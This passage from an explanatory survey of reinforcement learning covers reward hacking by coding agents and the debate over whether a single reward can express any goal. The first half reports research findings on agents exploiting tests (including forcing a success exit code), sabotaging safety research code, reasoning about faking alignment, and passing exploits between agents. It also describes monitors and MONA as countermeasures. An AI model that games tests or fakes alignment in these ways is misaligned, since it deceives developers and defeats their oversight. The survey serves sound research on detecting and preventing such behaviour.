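These findings conflict partly because the studies count different things. SpecBench's gap includes unfinished work, which stronger models produce less often. METR and the Qwen Team counted or described exploits, which may take skill to find. A more capable model has less need to cheat on a given task but more ability to do so, and which effect is larger can depend on the task. Training also affects how often models cheat. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which exploit rates rose from 0.6% to 13.9% after reinforcement learning.

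### From exploiting tests to other misconduct

An agent that learns to cheat on coding tests may misbehave elsewhere too. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model about several exploits, either through made-up documents or through instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks they knew were exploitable, taken from Anthropic's own training. One exploit made the test program exit with the code that signals success before any test could fail.

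The model learned to exploit the tests, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on measures of other misconduct, which the training had not rewarded. When given work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims in about half of its responses. It also cooperated with people who had harmful intentions.

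Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but misconduct continued when it worked as an agent. Three measures helped:

- preventing the exploits during training
- using more varied safety training
- telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable

The third remedy, called inoculation prompting, reduced the other misconduct by 75–90%, even though the model still exploited the tests in more than 99% of attempts. This suggests that the other misconduct came less from the exploit itself than from what the model associated with it. Rewarding an exploit may also strengthen a general tendency to break rules if the instructions forbid cheating, but it need not do so if they allow it. Inoculation is only a partial remedy, because the agent still produces code that doesn't work.

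The experiment shows that this spread can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and chose tasks where they would work. Several measures of misconduct also relied on constructed situations, so the 12% figure does not estimate how often a released model would sabotage its users' code.

Exploits may also pass from one agent to another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested coding models that worked with a separate planning model. The exploit rate was at or near zero with a clean planner, but ranged from 1% to 41% with a planner that favoured an exploit of the test configuration, depending on the coding model and how the two models interacted.

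### MONA: optimising one step at a time

Credit-assignment methods for long tasks try to pass the final reward back to the earlier steps that helped earn it. If an early step helped the agent cheat, that step also gets credit. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", therefore stops passing later rewards back to earlier steps.

An ordinary agent chooses each action to maximise the expected return. When a MONA agent chooses action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, it maximises only

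$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Setting the discount factor to 0 would have the same effect on later rewards. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The agent then learned to influence the copy, and multi-step exploits returned.

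#### The test-writing experiment

In the main coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, first wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The reward for the program was the share of those tests it passed, minus a penalty for length.

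One problem asked for a function that checks whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. If the agent writes ten correct tests, all with triangles that have them, a program that always answers yes passes all ten. The table shows the rewards for these tests and for a more varied set, using the experiment's weight of 0.1 for test quality and leaving out the length penalty.

| Tests | Test quality | Program | Total |
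|---|---|---|---|
| All with the answer yes | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Varied, with the program failing two | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the total reward, so the agent becomes more likely to write the easy tests. MONA credits the first step only with the 0.1 reward, which is the same for both sets of tests. The second step is still rewarded for passing whichever tests the agent wrote.

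Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent learned to write simple tests and earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward, but its programs did better on those tests, although both agents received the same ratings and test results.

MONA removed the advantage of easy tests but did not reward the agent for varied ones, so the result depended on the model already tending to write reasonable tests. The set-up also favoured the exploit. The length penalty usually subtracted between 0.2 and 1 point, so a trivial program scored better for being short as well as for passing. The researchers had also told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because its normal skill left little room for improvement.

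#### The cost of short-sighted training

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent learns an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy. If the approval comes from an expert's expected results, the agent gets at least as much measured reward as the expert.

MONA can miss good strategies that begin with a step the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose reorganising a database would reduce a coding agent's reward by 1 immediately but allow an improvement worth 10 on the next step. Without discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning counts this as a gain of 9. A MONA agent learns to take the first step only if the overseer's approval adds more than 1 to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which at first looked like a mistake to top players. They doubt that MONA could have learned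 it.

A simulation with longer episodes shows how the horizon affects this trade-off. The agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera saw a block go in. The agent could collect the reward twice by first blocking the camera and then pushing in both blocks. Agents with a long optimisation horizon learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one block as intended. When the approval was noisy, an intermediate horizon could still produce the intended behaviour. On a real task, a developer would have to find such a horizon without being able to see which policies were cheating.

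MONA also can't stop an exploit that takes only one step. In the test-writing task, the agent could still write a program that returned the expected outputs one by one, like the leap-year lookup. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. That would be hard to achieve for a coding agent that takes 130 turns, and the language-model experiments had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

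### Better checks and their limits

*The Verification Horizon* explores better ways to judge the work itself. A check must be practical to run throughout training, reflect what the user wants, and remain reliable when an agent optimises against it. The Qwen Team argues that tests are easy to run and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language-model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers are too scarce to rate millions of attempts.

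The team's first remedy was to check how the agent had obtained its result. In the training data, 60% of all attempts passed the tests, compared with 72% of those in which the agent retrieved a solution and 41% of those in which it tampered with the test system. The last figure may be lower because the team had already protected that system. The team then added a monitor that searched each attempt for signs of known exploits and penalised the actions involved. The team regularly reviewed new attempts and added any recurring exploit to those the monitor searched for.

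The table shows average results on three sets of real software problems. The first row is the sum of the other two.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with no exploit detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with an exploit detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |

A developer who looked only at the test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. But the same monitor penalised exploits during training and counted them afterwards, so the 0.6% figure excludes any exploits the monitor missed.

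On long tasks, developers can also check intermediate results. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), each step has its own tests, and most of these test suites also recheck earlier features, so an agent that adds a payment page but breaks the login page would usually fail the step. For steps that make code faster, the reward is a correctness score multiplied by a speed score, each either 0 or 1, so a program that runs ten times faster but gives wrong answers gets no reward. These checks still depend on someone knowing in advance what each step should achieve.

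For web pages, the Qwen Team compared judges that looked at code and screenshots with one that also clicked through the page in a browser. Models trained on the static judges raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. The interactive judge, which can detect faults that a screenshot can't show, such as a button that does nothing, led to better test scores and stable code length.

The team also trained on the reactions of engineers who used its coding assistant. Only 3.5% of the reactions were positive, because satisfied users mostly moved on to their next request, while 20% were negative. Training that made criticised behaviour less likely raised the success rate on one benchmark from 54.2% to 59.8%. The team considers user feedback relatively robust, and an experienced engineer can at least check whether the code works. But OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings suggests that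 robustness depends on the users and the task.

To evaluate complete programs built from a description, the team used another language-model agent. Early versions of this evaluator often read the code without running it. Some repaired the program before judging it, and others discounted failed tests. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%. A still longer list of rules lowered that share to 59.6%.

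The team used the evaluator to judge qualities that tests leave out, but measured this accuracy against the original programs' test suites. The result therefore shows only how well the evaluator predicts test results.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as agents improve, so developers must keep revising their checks. Its experiments support this as practical advice but do not prove it for every task. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program behaves as specified. The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program meets its specification, but the specification may omit something the user wanted.

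## The claim that one number can express any goal

All the systems described so far learned from a single number, even when their designers had several aims. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines this claim, known as the reward hypothesis.

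In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose that intelligence itself, including abilities such as perception, language and planning, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, needs perception to find nuts, memory to return to them and social skill to mislead thieves. They caution against confusing this proposal with the hypothesis that any goal can be expressed as a reward to maximise. Reward maximisation could produce intelligence even if some goals had no suitable reward, and every goal could have a suitable reward even if maximising one never made a learner intelligent.

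People debating this claim mix up three questions: whether a suitable number exists, whether a designer can find it, and whether a learner can learn from it. In Dota 2, a reward of 1 for winning is suitable and easy to write down, but learning from it was slow. In driving, the audit of published reward functions showed that even experts struggle to find a suitable number.

### The case for a single number

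Silver and colleagues argue that a single number can express a wide range of goals. It can represent a weighted sum of several aims, a trade-off between the present and the future, or a preference for seeking or avoiding risk. People can supply it as ratings when they recognise a good result but can't define one. An agent can also receive it at every step, and Silver and colleagues consider such intermediate feedback essential for learning from long or endless experience.

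"Reward is enough" argues that a method that can maximise any reward will also handle special cases, while methods built for special cases usually don't generalise. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames together, which researchers had earlier treated as separate problems.

AlphaZero is good evidence for a game with an exact objective. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience a learner would need elsewhere, and they note that learning fails in some artificial environments. They also expect intelligence to arise under many different rewards, even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected, because an agent could collect more pebbles by understanding tides, inventing tools or founding a company. If that is right, finding the correct reward matters more, since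 a wrong one could also produce a very capable agent. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) compare the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system uses all available resources to make paperclips.

### Two aims and a compromise

Vamplew and colleagues' main technical objection is that a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose a taxi can make a trip in three ways, scored for punctuality and comfort: (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). A passenger who wants neither aim to fail completely prefers (4, 4). If punctuality has weight $w$ and comfort has weight $1-w$, the three trips score

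$$10w, \qquad 10(1-w), \qquad 4$$

Whatever the weights, one of the first two options scores at least 5, so the compromise never scores highest. If the compromise were (6, 6), it would score highest under equal weights.

A non-linear formula also produces a single number and can pick (4, 4). For example, taking the smaller of each option's two scores gives 0, 0 and 4, so (4, 4) ranks highest. The example therefore refutes the claim that fixed weights can express any goal, but not the reward hypothesis.

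Rewarding the smaller of two scores causes a problem when rewards have to add up over steps. Suppose the taxi earns scores of (4, 0) in the first half of a trip and (0, 4) in the second. The smaller score is 0 in each half, so the step-by-step rewards add up to 0, although the trip's totals are (4, 4). A worse trip that earns (1, 1) in each half gets a total reward of 2, although its totals are only (2, 2).

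The designer can fix this by giving the reward at the end or rewarding the change in the smaller running total. The good trip then gets 0 in the first half and 4 in the second. But the same comfortable second half would get nothing if the first half had been late, so the reward now depends on the past. To predict it, the agent has to know both running totals. If each total is a whole number from 0 to 10, every state of the original problem becomes 121 states, so the agent has more to learn even though a single number can express the goal.

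Tossing a coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives average scores of (5, 5), which beats the compromise of (4, 4) on both aims. Someone who cares about averages over many trips should prefer the coin toss, while someone who cares about each trip should prefer the compromise. If the designer wants to maximize the smaller of the two averages, the coin toss scores 5 and each of its outcomes scores 0. No reward can express that ranking, because the expected value of a coin toss can't be higher than the value of its better outcome.

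Skalse and Abate argue in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that failures like this refute Sutton's claim. They say they prove that no single reward depending only on the current step can express certain multi-objective tasks, risk-averse tasks, or "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that lists of rewards are more general than single rewards. A single reward is a list with one entry, so a method for lists covers the single case, but not the other way round. They add that animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, whose importance changes with circumstances. This is weaker evidence against a single reward, because the reward for food can depend on how hungry the animal is. They argue more convincingly that, even if a suitable number exists, designers will often find it easier to specify several objectives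 than to combine them correctly in advance.

### A task that no reward on states and actions can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis on small, fully known environments. They considered only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on earlier ones. A designer might mean any of three things by a "task":

- a set of acceptable policies
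- a partial ranking of policies, for example into great, good and bad ones, with no opinion on the rest
- a partial ranking of trajectories, which are records of the states and actions in a run of fixed length

Abel and colleagues considered three meanings of "task": a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering over policies, and a partial ordering over trajectories. An ordering over trajectories can express a preference such as reaching the goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within 20. They proved that for each meaning there are tasks that no Markov reward can express.

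A version of their simplest example has two rooms. The agent moves back and forth between them and presses a red or a green button on each visit. The task is to use one colour in the left room and the other colour in the right room, and it doesn't matter which is which. With a Markov reward, pressing red on the left earns the same whatever the agent does on the right. If $V_{RG}$ is the return for red on the left and green on the right, and the other returns are written the same way, then

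$$V_{RG} + V_{GR} = V_{RR} + V_{GG}$$

If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, so no Markov reward can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

If the state includes the last button pressed, the button task needs only one reward signal, which gives 1 for pressing the other colour. As with the taxi's running totals, a single reward is enough once the state includes the relevant history.

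### An algorithm that finds the reward

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a task has a suitable Markov reward and constructs one if it does. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, compute the expected number of discounted visits to every state and action.
2. Do the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
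3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and the others to trail by at least $\epsilon$.
4. Find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If $\epsilon$ is above zero, those rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does.

Once the visit counts are known, all the requirements are linear in the rewards, so linear programming can solve them efficiently. In the button task, the requirements are $V_{RR} + \epsilon \le V_{RG}$ and $V_{GG} + \epsilon \le V_{RG}$, with $V_{RG} = V_{GR}$. Adding the two inequalities and using the equation above gives $2\epsilon \le 0$. This is impossible because $\epsilon$ is positive, so no reward meets the requirements and the algorithm returns no solution.

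This answers the design question only for small problems, because the designer has to know exactly how the environment behaves and list the acceptable policies. An environment with just 20 states and four actions has about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so a designer who is unsure where the agent will operate may have no correct choice.

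In experiments, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But real tasks are not random sets of policies, so these shares do not measure how often designers would encounter a task that no reward can express.

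The theorems don't cover learning, but one experiment tested it in a small grid with a goal and a fire. Q-learning quickly found an acceptable policy when trained on a reward from the reward-design algorithm. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues expected the faster learning, because the reward-design algorithm had already used detailed knowledge of which policies were acceptable.

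### Several rewards with minimum levels

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that two rewards can express the button task if the return from each must meet a minimum. The first reward gives 1 for each red press, and its return must be at least 2. The second gives −1 for each red press, and its return must be at least −8. The table shows the returns at a discount factor of 0.9, starting on the left.

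| Left, right | First return | Second return | Meets both minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, green | 0 | 0 | No |
| Green, red | 4.7 | −4.7 | Yes |
| Red, green | 5.3 | −5.3 | Yes |
| Red, red | 10 | −10 | No |

The two rewards set a lower and an upper limit on red presses. Miura proves that enough rewards of this kind can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical visit counts. One reward with a minimum level is enough only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same visit counts as a mixture of unacceptable ones. In the button task, choosing between the two acceptable policies by coin toss gives the same visit counts as choosing between the two unacceptable ones by coin toss, so one reward is not enough.

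Miura's result shows that suitable rewards exist, but it may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, and Miura gives no algorithm for finding them. The result also doesn't extend to all policies that choose at random. An agent that presses red half the time in both rooms has returns of 5 and −5, so it meets both minimums even though it often presses the same colour twice in a row.

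### When one reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over what happens, including preferences between gambles. Policies that lead to the same experiences must then rank equally, which excludes tasks that depend on what a policy would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues place five conditions, or axioms, on these preferences.

| Axiom | In plain words | Example that breaks it |
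|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy, if nothing makes them comparable |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change their order | Making the smaller of two averages as large as possible |
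| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety with absolute priority |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | The button task |

The first four axioms come from the economic theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If they hold, each complete history can be given a number, called a utility, and the agent should maximise expected utility. A designer could then set the reward at each step to the change in utility, as with the taxi's running totals, but computing that reward might require the whole history so far.

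The fifth axiom removes this need for memory. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five hold exactly when there is a reward $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ for which

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $h$ is a sequence of later steps, $t$ is the step before it, and $u$ is the utility. This is the ordinary discounted return, except that the discount factor can vary from step to step. The button task breaks the axiom because the press on the left reverses the preference on the right instead of only weakening it. Pressing red on the left makes green better on the right, and pressing green on the left makes red better.

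Some forms of caution about risk need memory too. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The designer scores each policy by its average total reward minus three times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. Bowling and colleagues note that adding the first reward to the state solves this kind of problem, because a single reward can then make the right policy best.

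It still can't reproduce the designer's full ranking. A coin toss between totals of 0 and 2 has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2, which is lower than the score for getting either total with certainty. This violates the independence axiom, and adding memory can't fix that. A designer could avoid the problem by expressing caution differently, for example by maximising the expected square root of the total.

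The theorem shows that the reward hypothesis holds, and one reward is enough, if the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for building the reward from such preferences. To use it, someone must know those preferences well enough to answer questions about gambles. The drivers in the earlier audit, for instance, would have to say what chance of a crash makes a trip as bad as staying at home.

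### Absolute priorities

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) examine goals in which safety comes before everything else. Their "Safety First" axiom makes any chance of a disaster worse than any safe outcome. Suppose the disaster is a crash. Arriving on time with no risk of a crash is better than arriving late safely, but adding even a tiny risk makes it worse. No probability of a crash makes the two options equally good, so continuity fails.

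In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences without continuity can still be represented numerically, though this may take a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to rewards collected over many steps. If there is one disaster to avoid, the agent first compares its options by the probability of staying safe and uses expected reward only to break ties.

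In a particular environment, a large enough penalty for disaster can often ensure that safer policies rank higher. Suppose that any two policies with different probabilities of disaster differ by at least 0.001, and that their other returns lie between 0 and 100. Any penalty above 100,000 then ranks the safer policy higher. No single penalty works in every environment, because another environment can always have a smaller minimum difference in risk. The designer would also have to know that minimum, and a learner may have trouble with rewards of such different sizes, as DQN did in Atari games.

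Few designers want a strict priority in practice. A taxi that put safety strictly first would never leave if staying parked lowered its risk by one in a trillion. A learning agent's estimates of two risks are also almost never exactly equal, so the agent would rarely consider its second objective. Some methods therefore let the agent give up a small amount of safety for other aims.

### Turning a constraint into a weight

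Another option is to maximise one objective while limiting another. The designer asks for the highest expected return $J_r$ among policies whose expected cost $J_c$ is at most $d$. A common way to train on this problem is to subtract a weighted penalty for exceeding the limit:

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so for a fixed weight the agent simply receives $r - \lambda c$ at each step. The training program then adjusts the weight by

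$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below it. The later version of soft actor-critic adjusts the weight of its entropy bonus in a similar way.

Suppose a taxi may brake hard once per trip on average and has three driving styles.

| Style | Earnings | Hard brakes | Score at weight $\lambda$ |
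|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 | $10 - 3\lambda$ |
| Medium | 7 | 1 | $7 - \lambda$ |
| Slow | 6 | 0 | $6$ |

The weight starts at 0 and is updated after each trip with a step size of 0.5, and the taxi always uses the best driving style for the current weight. The weight goes from 0 to 1, then repeats the cycle 2, 1.5, 1. The taxi drives fast at a weight of 1 and slowly at 1.5 and 2, so in the long run it drives fast on one trip in three. It averages exactly one hard brake and earnings of 7.33 per trip.

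No fixed weight produces this result reliably. The fast style is always best when the weight is below 4/3, the slow style is always best when it is above 4/3, and the two tie at exactly 4/3. If the developer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the taxi may brake hard three times on every trip. If the limit applies to each trip separately, medium is the right style, but no weight gives it the highest score, just as none did for (4, 4).

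Bowling and colleagues show that constraints like this can break independence. Medium is better than fast here because fast exceeds the limit. But if the taxi drives slowly on two trips in three, driving fast on the rest earns more than driving at medium speed, and both mixtures stay within the limit. Mixing both styles with the same third one has reversed their order, which independence doesn't allow. So a constraint can't always be turned into a single fixed reward, even though training can use an adjustable one.

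A limit is often easier to choose than a weight. A taxi company can discuss how many hard brakes passengers will accept without putting a price on each one. Learning is harder with a limit, however, because the weight changes during training, which changes the reward, and the value estimates then have to be updated.

Designers can also postpone choosing a trade-off until after training. Vamplew and colleagues propose training policies for many possible priorities, choosing one, and revising the choice after people review the results, much as some driving planners take their reward weights as an input. This avoids retraining whenever priorities change, and it lets people see what they would gain or lose by choosing another policy. Someone still has to choose, and the number of policies to learn can grow quickly. When language-model developers add several rewards into one total before training,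 they lose some of this information about trade-offs.

### Replies since 2024

Recent critics go further than asking for more rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names the reward hypothesis as one of three assumptions the field should relax. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes dropping the reward function and planning directly with predictions of when a course of action will meet its goals and constraints. It calls the hypothesis a barrier to progress because no known way of breaking up value functions solves a sparse-reward problem as large as a Zelda game. This objection is about learning and planning, since a reward for finishing the game would still state the goal correctly.

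Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward as a language and preferences as its meaning. Two rewards can then express the same preferences but differ in how easy they are to use. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes the reward without changing the best policy. Similarly, a person who wants to eat out less might find it easier to plan to cook at home more often.

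Abel and Ho list several more expressive ways to state goals than an ordinary Markov reward, including average reward, constraints and ordered priorities. They also describe 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a total within a given range, which an agent can pursue if its state includes a running total. The main advantage of a Markov reward is that values are easy to compute from it. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a goal should satisfy, and to what extent designers should choose axioms because they make learning easier.
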